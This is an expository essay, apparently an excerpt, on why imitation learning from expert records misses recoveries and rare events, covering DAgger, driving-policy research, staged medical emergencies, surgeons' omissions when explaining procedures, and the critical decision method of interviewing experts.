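Some events are rare because the expert is good at the job. In a record of 20,000 batches, a careless clerk who pays a duplicate invoice once in 100 batches will leave about 200 examples of getting the money back, while a careful clerk who does it once in 10,000 will leave about two. Most developers would rather train a system on the careful clerk's record, but the system will probably make more mistakes than she does and will have hardly any examples of how to correct them.

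Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau trained ALVINN, a small neural network, to steer a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University using examples of a person driving. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains that the person kept to the middle of the road, so the examples didn't show how to get back there. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted each camera image by up to 1.25 metres and rotated it by up to 6 degrees, making 14 extra images in which the van appeared out of position. It paired each one with an adjusted steering direction. After about five minutes of human driving, the network could drive on several kinds of road at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

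The driver never demonstrated those recoveries. Pomerleau calculated them by assuming that a driver who had drifted off-centre would still aim for the same point ahead. That assumption is surely close to the truth on an empty road, but a driver with a cyclist alongside might do something else.

Nearly three decades later the same gap appeared in a much larger data set. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, on some 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. With imitation alone, the simulated car could get stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or hit it. The researchers then altered some of the recorded paths, moving the car by up to half a metre and turning it by up to 60 degrees before bringing it smoothly back. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road.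 These gave the policy examples of collisions, which the real recordings lacked, so the researchers could add effective penalties for colliding and for leaving the road.

They tested the resulting models in 20 simulated situations where the car approached a bend out of position. The pure imitator recovered in none, a version with altered paths but no penalties recovered in about half, and the final version recovered in all 20. Yet on recordings of ordinary driving, the pure imitator predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the final version, so a developer who compared the two on held-out recordings would have chosen the worse driver. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the system meets when it runs.

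### How errors compound

A policy's mistakes affect which situations it meets next, so a low error rate on the expert's recordings can become a high one in use. Suppose a steering policy errs in 0.1 per cent of the situations that the expert meets, and a run lasts 100 steps. If every error affected only one step, a run would average 0.1 wrong steps. In the worst case, the first error takes the car into a situation that isn't in the recordings, and every later step is wrong too. A run then averages 4.9 wrong steps. Doubling its length to 200 steps raises the average to 18.8, nearly four times as many.

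Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this growth. Let *T* be the number of steps, let ε be the policy's error rate in the states the expert visits, and let each step cost at most 1. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ *T*²ε

For some tasks, the loss actually grows with the square of the task's length, so no better bound of this kind is possible without further assumptions.

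The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The developer first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations and then lets it act. The expert says what she would have done in each state the policy reached. The developer adds her answers to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the best of these policies satisfies

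extra cost ≤ *u T* ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in states that the learners themselves reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover in five steps, the example above gives about 0.5 wrong steps in a run of 100 and 1 in a run of 200, ignoring the constant.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering. Recording more of the person's laps did not improve the ordinary imitator, because the laps were nearly all the same and included no examples of recovering from the imitator's mistakes. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning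 program, always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never included Mario standing right next to an obstacle. DAgger's policies also got stuck there in early rounds, but they learned to jump after being trained on the expert's actions for those positions.

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and a setting where a half-trained policy can safely make mistakes, such as a kart game but not a neonatal ward. It also depends on mistakes being reversible. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, *u* is as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also helps only with situations the learner causes. Letting a policy process the clerk's invoices would produce plenty of duplicate payments for her to correct, but it would not make the payment system crash more often.

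### Is querying the expert necessary?

Later work has shown that compounding is a smaller problem than the quadratic bound suggests in some tasks and a much larger one in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reanalysed plain imitation from recordings. Until a learner first departs from what the expert would do, it sees only what she would have seen, so the important quantity is the chance that it departs at least once in a run. With a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each step, that chance is 9.5 per cent over 100 steps. A longer run gives the learner more opportunities to go wrong, but each demonstration also contains more examples. These two effects can cancel out if the same rule governs every step.

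Their main bound applies when the expert always does the same thing in the same state and the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, a standard way of scoring predicted probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8*R* log(2*N* / δ) / *n*

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, *N* is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and *R* is the largest total reward possible in a run. If rewards arrive at every step, *R* grows in proportion to the length, and so does the bound. If the total is capped, the length drops out altogether. Foster and colleagues also proved that methods that query the expert, such as DAgger, can't improve on this in general without further assumptions about the policies.

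The result assumes that the expert's own policy is one of the candidates. If the record lacks a cue she uses, such as the infant's mottled skin, no policy based on the record is the same as hers, and the dependence on length can return. The learner also needs more demonstrations if the expert varies what she does. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with length in an Atari game or for a simulated walking robot. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complicated expert.

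The bound is also an average over runs. If payment crashes happen once in 10,000 batches, a policy that fails completely in every crash loses only 0.0001 of the total reward on average, so it can satisfy a very strict guarantee.

One of their constructed examples contains a state where the expert's action would immediately reveal which of two policies she follows, but she never goes there. Learning from recordings doesn't use this state, and neither does DAgger. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks what she would do can identify her policy after a few tries. Similarly, someone could invent an invoice from a sanctioned company and ask the clerk how to handle it.

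The problem is worse for tasks like steering, because a learner can match an expert's steering angle only approximately, whereas it can match a choice between "pay" and "hold" exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small differences can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. An error of one millimetre that grew by 10 per cent at each step would reach about 14 metres after 100 steps. This can happen even where disturbances die out on their own, if the learned policy is simple and responds smoothly to its inputs. In their proof, the same recordings fit two different systems, and a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem if it can't interact with the environment. Where disturbances don't die out on their own, no method that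 learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also has continuous actions, did not show the effect. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain imitation works if the expert's own runs are varied enough, so a slightly unsteady expert can be better to learn from than a perfectly steady one.

Developers can also disturb the expert's actions deliberately. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed adding random noise to the expert's actions as she performs them. The data then include her corrections, and in theory nobody has to consult her again. On one simulated running robot, this did about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. They also showed that committing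 to short sequences of actions, instead of reacting at every step, prevents errors from growing exponentially where disturbances die out on their own. But the added noise produces recoveries only from small deviations, so a driver whose steering wheel keeps twitching will show how she straightens the car but not how she handles a burst tyre.

### Recording recoveries on purpose

Many robot developers now collect larger recoveries deliberately. In *RaC* (2025), human operators take over from a robot, move it back to a position it can handle, and then show it how to continue. Moving back doesn't advance the task, but it teaches the robot to try again. If an operator moves the arm away from a block because the robot is unreliable in its current position, an algorithm that infers a reward function from the recording might mistakenly assign a higher reward to being further from the block.

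Recoveries can also be recorded without a robot. For *EgoRecovery* (2026), people set up failures by hand and used a first-person camera to film themselves recovering from them. This produced more than ten times as much usable material per hour as operating a robot remotely.

Recorded corrections appear to help more than the same amount of ordinary demonstrations. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) compares the two on two real tasks, stacking blocks and putting a block in a basket. The researchers took two copies of the same trained policy and gave one more demonstrations from normal starting positions and the other an equal amount of recorded corrections from failures that the original policy had reached, including missed grasps and dropped blocks. The corrections helped more, although two short tasks with 50 trials each are a narrow test.

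Some failures yield few usable corrections. *Learning from Failure* (2026) examines 37 failed attempts and describes a method that generates corrections automatically. Most of the method's usable corrections came from failures where the robot was still close to a successful path, within about 3 centimetres on average. In failures that were further off but still recoverable, the method could use only 24 per cent of the recorded frames. In others, the scene had changed so much that the robot could no longer complete the task. The robot then cannot return to the original plan and needs to know what matters next.

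### Why routine work says little about disasters

The penalty an expert attaches to a disaster has very little effect on her behaviour when the disaster is unlikely. Suppose a driver on an empty street can keep to her normal speed or crawl, and the difference in reward between the two equals the log-odds of her choosing one over the other. Crawling reduces her reward by 2 through lost time and lowers her chance of hitting someone by one in a million. That extra safety is worth 0.0001 to her if she counts a collision as −100, and 0.01 if she counts it as −10,000. She will choose the normal speed on 88.1 per cent of trips in the first case and 88.0 per cent in the second. Over 20,000 trips the difference is about 21 trips, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 46.

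Recording more trips would reduce the effect of chance, but the observer still couldn't determine the penalty without knowing exactly how much the driver valued her time. A driver with the mild penalty who loses 1.9901 rather than 2 by crawling behaves exactly like the driver with the severe penalty.

Then a child runs into the road. If the driver brakes, she has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the child. If she swerves, she will certainly hit a parked car, which she counts as −50. Under the mild penalty, braking has an expected value of −10, so she should brake. Under the severe one, it has an expected value of −1,000, so she should swerve, but a system that had learned the mild penalty from her ordinary trips would brake.

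The severe-penalty driver would seem to shift her priority in the emergency from saving time to protecting people, although her reward function stays the same. In other cases the rule itself changes. Pomerleau combined two networks, one that followed the road and one that avoided obstacles. The road-following network steered unless the obstacle-avoidance network output a sharp turn, which then took precedence. Pomerleau wrote that rule by hand. Each network was trained separately on its own task, and neither one's training covered when the other should take over.

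Waymo's researchers later supplied priorities of this kind as a reward function. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with trial and error in simulation, and their reward function penalised coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. They used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and a separate model rated how likely each segment was to lead to a collision or near miss. The table gives the results for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the segments. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered compared with the human driver.

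| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward function alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward function | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than the better of the two imitators. Across all segments, it did about as well as that imitator but covered less of the route. The reward function penalised getting close to things and did not reward progress, so the cautious driving is not surprising. Adding a small reward for progress got the car further along its route with little loss of safety. The recordings therefore did not settle how much progress the car should give up to avoid a collision, and the researchers decided this through their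 choice of reward terms and weights.

A weakness of the test was that the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method, and in 15 of them a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car had left the recorded path. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures of the imitator that practised in simulation.

By 2026 developers could generate many of the missing situations. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that produces matching camera and laser data for scenes such as a tornado, a flooded street, and a reckless driver leaving the road. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the simulator runs on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that builds virtual environments from text. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the simulator lets the company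 explore situations its cars have never observed. NVIDIA has a generative simulator for similar purposes. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* generates harder versions of rare events from real driving logs and trains the driving policy on them by trial and error.

A shortage of rare situations is therefore a much smaller obstacle for driving than it was in 2018. But nobody demonstrated how to drive in the generated tornado. Training by trial and error in that tornado requires a reward function that already specifies, for example, how much damage to the car is acceptable to get a passenger to shelter. If the developers take that figure from a reward function learned on ordinary trips, it may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, as in the example of the driver and the child.

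### Putting experts in staged emergencies

Researchers who study people under pressure also create rare events and put real experts in them. The usual alternative is to interview people about emergencies they remember, but each person remembers a different one.

Militello, Salwei and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, describe a study at several sites in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through four simulated crises: low blood pressure after surgery, chest pain before surgery, breathlessness after surgery, and agitation on waking from the anaesthetic. Weinger, Anders and colleagues (2023) add in *Cognitive interviews* that a 40-minute interview followed each crisis, covering how and why the participant had made each decision. Participants got no feedback until the end of the day.

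If all 102 participants completed all four crises, the study produced 408 examples. If each crisis happened once in 10,000 operations, a hospital would have to record about a million operations to capture each one 100 times, and the patients would all be different. In the study, every participant faced the same four patients, so differences between the participants' decisions must come from the participants or from how the simulated cases unfolded in response to them.

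The researchers analysed 64 of the interview transcripts and found that anaesthesiologists interpreted and managed the same case in different ways. A record of their actions alone would not show whether two of them wanted different things for the patient or had reached different diagnoses. Each one's diagnosis is a hidden cue, like the infant's skin colour. The interviews can help separate the two explanations, but they require considerable work. Militello and colleagues had to standardise the questions across a large team, train the interviewers, and find a way to analyse far more material than such studies usually produce.

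The interviews may also have changed the behavior they were meant to measure. Weinger and colleagues wanted to know whether experienced clinicians would find the interviews useful for reflection and learning. If the clinicians did, a participant may have handled the fourth crisis differently than she would have if it had come first.

### Would they do the same with a real patient?

Experts may behave differently in a simulator, even with the same priorities, because they expect something to go wrong. Suppose crises occur once in 10,000 operations, and a warning sign appears in every crisis and in 1 per cent of ordinary operations. In a hospital, the chance that the sign indicates a crisis is then about 1 per cent. In a simulator, participants know that the researchers have probably prepared something, so they might reasonably put that chance at 50 per cent.

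Suppose an anaesthesiologist can give a drug that would prevent a crisis but has side effects with a penalty of 1. In the hospital, where the chance of a crisis is about 1%, she should give it only if her penalty for a crisis is above about 100. In the simulator, where the chance is 50%, she should give it if her penalty is above 2. If she gives it in the simulator, an analyst who used the hospital's odds would conclude that her penalty is above 100, although her choice shows only that it is above 2. To infer the penalty correctly, the analyst must ask her how likely she thought a crisis was, or tell her the odds beforehand.

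A simulator also puts no real patient at risk, so a participant might try a treatment that she would otherwise consider too risky. But she also knows that researchers are watching, and might follow the textbook more closely than she does at work. These two influences have opposite effects on her choices and probably vary between people, so an analyst can't remove them with a single correction.

Simulation is probably most reliable for finding out what experts notice and which responses they know, since these depend less on what is at stake. It is a weaker guide to how much they would sacrifice to avoid a bad outcome, so researchers also need evidence from real emergencies. *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?* reports what anaesthesia staff at a large academic medical centre said about critical events from the previous three to six months, including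 whether they had used the department's existing emergency aids and, if not, why. Such answers concern real patients and consequences, but they depend on memory, and no two people are describing the same event.

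## What experts leave out when they explain their work

The simplest way to fill the gaps in the accounts clerk's record is to ask her how she handles an invoice. Her answer would probably include things that no software captured, such as why she holds large payments until the end of the month, but it would also leave out much of what she does. The most detailed counts of such omissions come from studies of surgeons, whose trainees depend on their explanations. Researchers have recorded surgeons' *unaided accounts* (descriptions given without structured questioning) and checked them against fuller lists of what each procedure involves.

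### How practice makes a skill hard to describe

When the clerk was new, she matched each invoice to an order, checked the supplier's bank details and then looked for duplicates. She had to think about each step and could have listed them all. After several thousand invoices, she looks at the screen and knows whether to pay. Psychologists call this change *automaticity*. With practice, people do a task faster and with less conscious attention, and they find it harder to report the separate steps.

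Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, describe skill development as a change from declarative knowledge (facts a person can hold in mind and state) to procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). On their account, the steps blend together as the skill develops, until the expert can no longer access some of them. If so, experts will be worst at describing the parts of the job they have practised most.

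### Surgeons explaining operations

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons performing a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, while a trainee watched. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then went through the video with each surgeon and asked about their decisions. The team used these interviews to compile a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, then compared it with what each surgeon had said while teaching.

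The surgeons mentioned between 46 and 61 per cent of the steps, but explained how to perform only 26 to 50 per cent of them. For example, a trainee told only to pass the tube through the splenic flexure, a sharp bend in the bowel, still doesn't know how to do it. The surgeons mentioned a smaller share of the decisions, between 25 and 43 per cent. One decision is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, and a record of careful work would seldom reveal that limit.

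*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examines how surgeons teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck into the windpipe and inserts a breathing tube. The researchers filmed three surgeons teaching it and compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps.

| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out | Share left out |
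|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

Altogether, the surgeons left out about 60 per cent of the list. They explained how to perform only 13 per cent of the 27 actions.

The researchers later interviewed the same three surgeons. When first asked to describe the operation without prompting, the surgeons mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44 per cent). This was only slightly more than the 18 or so they had mentioned while teaching, so the demands of teaching were probably not the main reason they left steps out. When the interviewer then asked structured questions, the average rose to 31 steps (66 per cent).

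A third study examined how surgeons describe inserting a temporary shunt, a tube that carries blood past an injury in the main artery of the thigh. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked four trauma surgeons to describe the procedure from memory and five others to describe it with surgical instruments and visual aids. A tenth surgeon, chosen at random, had a structured interview. The nine surgeons without structured questions omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions, and the single interview produced a more complete and accurate description. The surgeons who had instruments described the steps more fully than those working from memory, which suggests that experts remember some missing steps when they have something to work with.

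### Lost, or just not mentioned?

Automaticity, the usual explanation for these results, does not fit all of them. The cricothyrotomy surgeons gave the 11 extra steps when questioned, so they must still have known them. The steps had not come to mind earlier, much as the business students in Bond and colleagues' studies recognised important objectives that they had failed to list.

The operation studied also doesn't fit the automaticity theory well. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe the cricothyrotomy as fairly straightforward and not performed very often, even by experts. Surgeons routinely cut and hold back tissue, so automaticity could explain why they seldom said how to perform an action. It explains the missing decisions less well, because deciding to open a patient's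 neck is not habitual.

Surgeons may also have left out some steps because they assumed the trainee already knew them, or saw no need to describe a movement the trainee was watching. Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule out deliberate simplification by asking their surgeons for a second full description after the colonoscopy, when they had no trainee to consider. But the published percentages come from the teaching session, so they don't show how much of the omitted material the surgeons included the second time.

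How a developer should recover a missing step depends on why the expert left it out. If the clerk checks bank details but didn't think to mention it, the developer can find out by asking her. If she no longer notices that she does it, she may sincerely deny it, so the developer would do better to watch her work.

### Right answers with incomplete explanations

Counting missing steps doesn't show whether an account contains enough for someone else to reach the expert's answers. Physics problems help here because researchers can score the answer and the explanation separately. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, asked 60 students and aerospace employees to predict the paths of moving objects, such as a ball rolling off a cliff, and to write down their reasons. Half counted as experienced, meaning only that they had taken a college physics course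 with lab work.

The experienced group got 75 per cent of the paths right, but on average the judges scored the explanations for half of each person's right answers as wrong or incomplete. A second experiment used 148 people and a stricter definition of experience, which also required a good score on a physics test. The experienced group now included a few physics graduate students from MIT, and the share of right answers with wrong or incomplete explanations fell to a third.

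Most of the faulty explanations in the first experiment (348 of 514) were incomplete. They left out a necessary factor, restated the problem or were too vague to score. A full explanation of the cliff problem, for example, has to mention both the ball's constant forward speed and its downward acceleration. Cooke and Breedin did not test whether anyone could predict the paths from the explanations alone. But a program written from an explanation that mentioned only gravity would drop the ball straight down the cliff face, even if the person explaining had drawn the correct curve.

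Asking for more detail made little difference. In the second experiment, the researchers told people to explain each answer as if to someone who knew nothing about the problem, and showed them long examples. Vague or incomplete explanations fell only from 48 to 44 per cent of the total. In the first experiment, 202 of the 206 correct explanations accompanied a correct path. A complete explanation was therefore good evidence of a right answer, while an incomplete one was much weaker evidence of a wrong one.

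Cooke and Breedin proposed that people construct an explanation when asked for one, using the wording of the problem and whatever relevant knowledge comes to mind. The same person often gave different kinds of explanation for problems that depend on the same physics. On this view, predicting a path and explaining it are separate tasks, and the explanation may not describe how the person made the prediction.

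In *Relative consistency and subjects' "theories" in domains such as naive physics* (1994), Ranney objected that written explanations may look incomplete only because they are short. A researcher reading one can't ask the writer what it means, and Ranney had found that some people say "straight path" when they mean a smooth curve without corners. In *Naive misconceptions of Cooke and Breedin's research* (1994), Cooke and Breedin replied that many people had written at length, mostly repeating the problem, and "simply did not know what to write".

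They also warned that an interviewer's questions can suggest the answers. Their second experiment included seven true-or-false statements about *impetus*, the mistaken idea that a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it going and gradually runs out. All but three of the 148 people answered at least one of these in line with impetus, although nobody had used the idea consistently in their own explanations. Similarly, a surgeon who is asked whether they check for something may say yes because it sounds like good practice, even if they don't usually do it. Some of the 11 extra steps could have come from questions like this.

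### How far to trust the 70 per cent

The surgical figures come from very few people. The three surgeons who taught the cricothyrotomy each had five decisions to mention, and together they missed about 11 of the 15. If those 15 were independent, the true omission rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 89 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because they come from only three people and five decisions and so are not independent. Clark and colleagues used nine unaided accounts but compared them with just one structured interview, and the surgeon interviewed may have been unusually good at explaining things.

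The figure has nevertheless spread beyond the operations that researchers have tested. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* states that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70 per cent of the critical decisions in a procedure. All three surgical studies come from the University of Southern California or from researchers based there. The Seagate executives typically left out most of the objectives on their combined list, which suggests that large omissions are not limited to surgery, but no study here supports a single rate for experts in general.

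A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a complete list. Physics has correct answers that don't depend on what experts remember, but scoring can still go wrong even there. Ranney pointed out that two of the three cliff drawings that Cooke and Breedin scored as correct show the ball falling vertically before it lands, which it would not do without air resistance. Four judges with extensive training in physics had agreed that these were the best of the options.

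Surgery has no such independent answer. Campbell and colleagues made their list for the cricothyrotomy by interviewing six trauma surgeons separately, sending each one a written version to correct, merging the six versions and sending the result round again. They called it the "gold standard", but it came from the same kind of interview that the omission studies were meant to test. Sullivan and colleagues' list was even less independent, because it came from the same three surgeons they were testing. They also had only one analyst and nobody to check the coding.

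When several experts' lists of steps are merged, each expert can appear to have forgotten steps that were never part of their own method. Suppose six surgeons have 28 steps in common, and each also uses three steps that none of the others use. The merged list contains 46 steps. A surgeon who described her own method perfectly would mention 31 of them, or 67 per cent, and would appear to have left out a third. The surgeons in the cricothyrotomy study also averaged 31 out of 46 after structured questioning, so that score alone doesn't show that they were still leaving anything out. Real surgeons would probably remove some of one another's habits when they reviewed the merged list. But experts do differ. Militello and colleagues found that anaesthesiologists managed the same simulated patient in different ways.

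The rise from 20 steps to 31 is better evidence, because it compares the same surgeons against the same list. However, the questions came after the free description, so some of the rise may be due to the extra time and second attempt.

The percentages also depend on how finely the list divides the work. *Creation of a universal language for surgical procedures using the step‐by‐step framework* notes that published descriptions of the same operation can differ greatly in which steps they include and where one step ends and the next begins. Campbell and colleagues' checklist for the cricothyrotomy has 17 steps, while the list in the omission study has 46. One of the 17 is preparing the equipment, which includes testing the tube's inflatable cuff, rearranging the tube's inner parts and attaching a carbon dioxide monitor. A surgeon who said only "get the equipment ready" would omit no steps if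 the list counted this as one step, but would omit three if it counted those tasks separately.

Other errors lead the studies to undercount what experts omit. If none of the six surgeons mentioned a cue, it is not on the list, and nobody counts as having omitted it. The studies could therefore overstate how many known steps experts leave out and still miss knowledge that never came up in an interview.

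Campbell and colleagues also tested whether the fuller list was useful by teaching the operation to 26 medical students and trainee surgeons. Those whose lesson drew on the interviews scored an average of 17.8 out of 19 when they performed the operation on a model, against 15.1 for those who had the usual lesson. The scoring checklist came from the same interviews, which favoured the first group. The interview-based lesson seems to have helped more with recognising when not to operate than with knowing where to cut, even though the usual lesson covered both. When trainees rated their own confidence from 0 to 10, the groups averaged 9.0 and 5.1 on when not to operate, but 9.0 and 8.9 on where to cut. These ratings may be unreliable, because the group sizes given with them don't match those in the rest of the paper.

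### What each source leaves out

A recording may clearly show a step that an expert leaves out of an account. A camera could capture at least part of every step on Campbell and colleagues' 17-step checklist except the first, which is to have the correct reasons for operating. The table compares a record of actions, an unaided account and the finished product, such as a paid invoice or a patient with a breathing tube in place.

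| What a learner needs | Record of actions | Unaided account | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps taken | Mostly present | About half missing | Missing, apart from traces |
| How to perform them | Movements present; touch and force usually missing | Mostly missing | Missing |
| Cues the expert noticed | Missing unless something recorded them | Often missing | Missing |
| Reasons for decisions | Missing | Mostly missing | Missing |
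| Overall purpose | Missing, since several may fit | Usually stated in general terms | Partly visible |
| Whether the work succeeded | Often missing | Depends on the expert's opinion | Present, if someone can judge it |
| Limits that were never tested | Missing | Present only if they come to mind | Missing |

Only some of the entries for unaided accounts come from measurements in the surgical studies. The others are judgements based on cases such as that of the nurse who noticed an infant's mottled skin.

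The cricothyrotomy figures give a rough idea of how much a developer could gain by combining sources. While teaching, the surgeons mentioned about 18 of the 46 steps. If a video captured all 27 actions, adding the four pieces of knowledge and 1.4 decisions that the average surgeon mentioned would bring the total to about 32 steps, or 70 per cent. That is slightly more than structured questioning achieved without a video. But 70 per cent is optimistic, because a video can show that a surgeon touched the neck before cutting but not what she felt there.

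The result of the work can reveal mistakes that the log and the expert's explanation don't. If the bank later reports that an invoice the clerk paid was fraudulent, the developer learns that the payment was a mistake, even though it looked normal in the log and the clerk would have defended it.

Disagreements between sources are useful too. The clerk might say that she checks the bank details of every new supplier, while the log shows that she skips the check for invoices under $500. She may have forgotten to mention an exception she makes on purpose, or she may have become careless about small amounts. The developer couldn't tell which from either source, but after comparing them would know to ask her why she skips those checks.

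Combining the sources helps much less with decisions. In the cricothyrotomy example, about 14 steps are missing from both the video and the account. All of them are clinical knowledge or decisions, and a successful operation would not reveal them either. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* describes cognitive task analysis as particularly targeting decisions that nobody can observe directly and the knowledge behind them.

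## Interview methods that recover expert knowledge

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) interviews are designed to recover decisions and knowledge that are missing from both recordings and experts' unaided accounts. In most of them, the interviewer questions the expert closely about one case, real or staged, instead of asking for a general description of the work.

The best-known interview method for recovering expert knowledge is the critical decision method (CDM). Gary Klein developed it in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco during a project with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to his *Critical Decision Method*. Klein and MacGregor described the procedure in their Army report that year, and Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published it in a journal in 1989. The CDM grew out of the critical incident technique, a 1954 method for reconstructing what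 people did in a particular event. Brown, Power and Gore explain in *Cognitive Task Analysis* (2024) that the older technique describes behaviour, whereas the CDM uses the event to find out how the expert was thinking.

### Why the incident should be unusual

A CDM interview starts with choosing an incident. Klein and MacGregor looked for real incidents, usually from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. They also welcomed incidents in which the expert had made a mistake, because mistakes are good evidence of how people use what they know.

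They chose cases between the routine and the completely novel, where expertise is "stretched far enough to become visible". They avoided routine cases, for which they thought an ordinary task analysis was enough, because most trained people handle those well. A family doctor and a specialist, for example, will probably treat an ordinary sore throat in much the same way, so the case reveals little of what the specialist knows. They left completely novel events to basic research. In such an event, an expert presumably has few similar cases to recognise, so an interview about it would reveal more about improvising than about experience.

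The method has to rely on memory, because researchers cannot schedule a real emergency to watch, and people are usually unwilling to think aloud while dealing with one. But memory covers a longer period than most recordings. Suppose the accounts clerk has processed 5,000 batches a year for ten years. If 1 in 10,000 crashes the payment system, she will have dealt with about five crashes. Three months of recording would cover 1,250 batches and have only a 12 per cent chance of including a crash.

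Because these interviews focus on unusual incidents, they are a poor guide to how often situations occur. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts recall vivid events easily, even rare ones, and that this affects which incidents they describe. If a developer trained a policy only on clerks' most memorable invoices, fraud would look far more common than it is, and the policy would hold too many payments. The developer still needs ordinary demonstrations to show how common each situation is.

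### A tanker fire, pass by pass

An appendix to Klein and MacGregor's report describes a fire that one chief had fought 18 months before the interview. Klein and MacGregor preferred more recent incidents, but they had found that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year or more. The appendix merges everything the chief told them into one story, and the report's interview guide shows which kind of question is meant to elicit each part.

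The interviewer begins by asking for the whole story from the moment of the alarm, and interrupts as little as possible. Klein and MacGregor found that this made officers more cooperative, because the interviewer came across as a listener rather than an interrogator. In one case, a tanker full of jet fuel overturned and caught fire on an interstate ramp during the morning rush hour, with a second tanker about 50 feet behind it. The chief had never dealt with a tanker fire. He called for a foam unit, had the first crews set up streams of water, and contained the fire after more than an hour. A log of radio calls and equipment would include most of this.

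Next, the interviewer and the chief put the events in order and estimate how long each one took, often with a sketch map. The chief reached the ramp within two minutes of the call and about 30 seconds later learned what the tanker was carrying. The first engines had no hydrant water for about 15 minutes after they arrived. A crew started with a small hose because the large one would have emptied the engine's own tank in about a minute. An algorithm given a record of the actions but not of the water supply might infer that the chief preferred small hoses.

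The interviewer then marks the decision points, which are moments when the chief could have acted differently. They include moments when he saw no alternative but a less experienced officer might have done something else. At each one, the interviewer can ask about his goal, the information he had and how far he trusted it, what he expected to happen, which other options he considered, and why he chose as he did. Arranged by decision, the chief's account looks like this:

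| What he noticed | What he took it to mean | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Black smoke some distance from the reported address | The fire was not where the dispatcher had said | Drove to the smoke and corrected the address |
| The tank had split lengthwise, not in half | An explosion was less likely | Went to help people move the injured driver away |
| The driver said the load was jet fuel | Not stated, but foam is standard for burning fuel | Called for the foam unit |
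| The flames were burning straight up | The fire would not spread much, but other pockets of fuel might explode | Kept crews back until streams of water protected them |
| A storm sewer behind him burst into flame | Burning fuel was in the sewers, and he could not manage both problems | Called another alarm and gave the sewers to the next chief |

A log would omit the middle column and much of the left-hand one. A photograph could show the split in the tank, but not that it mattered. A system that copied the chief without using this cue could learn to approach any burning tanker, even one that had broken in half.

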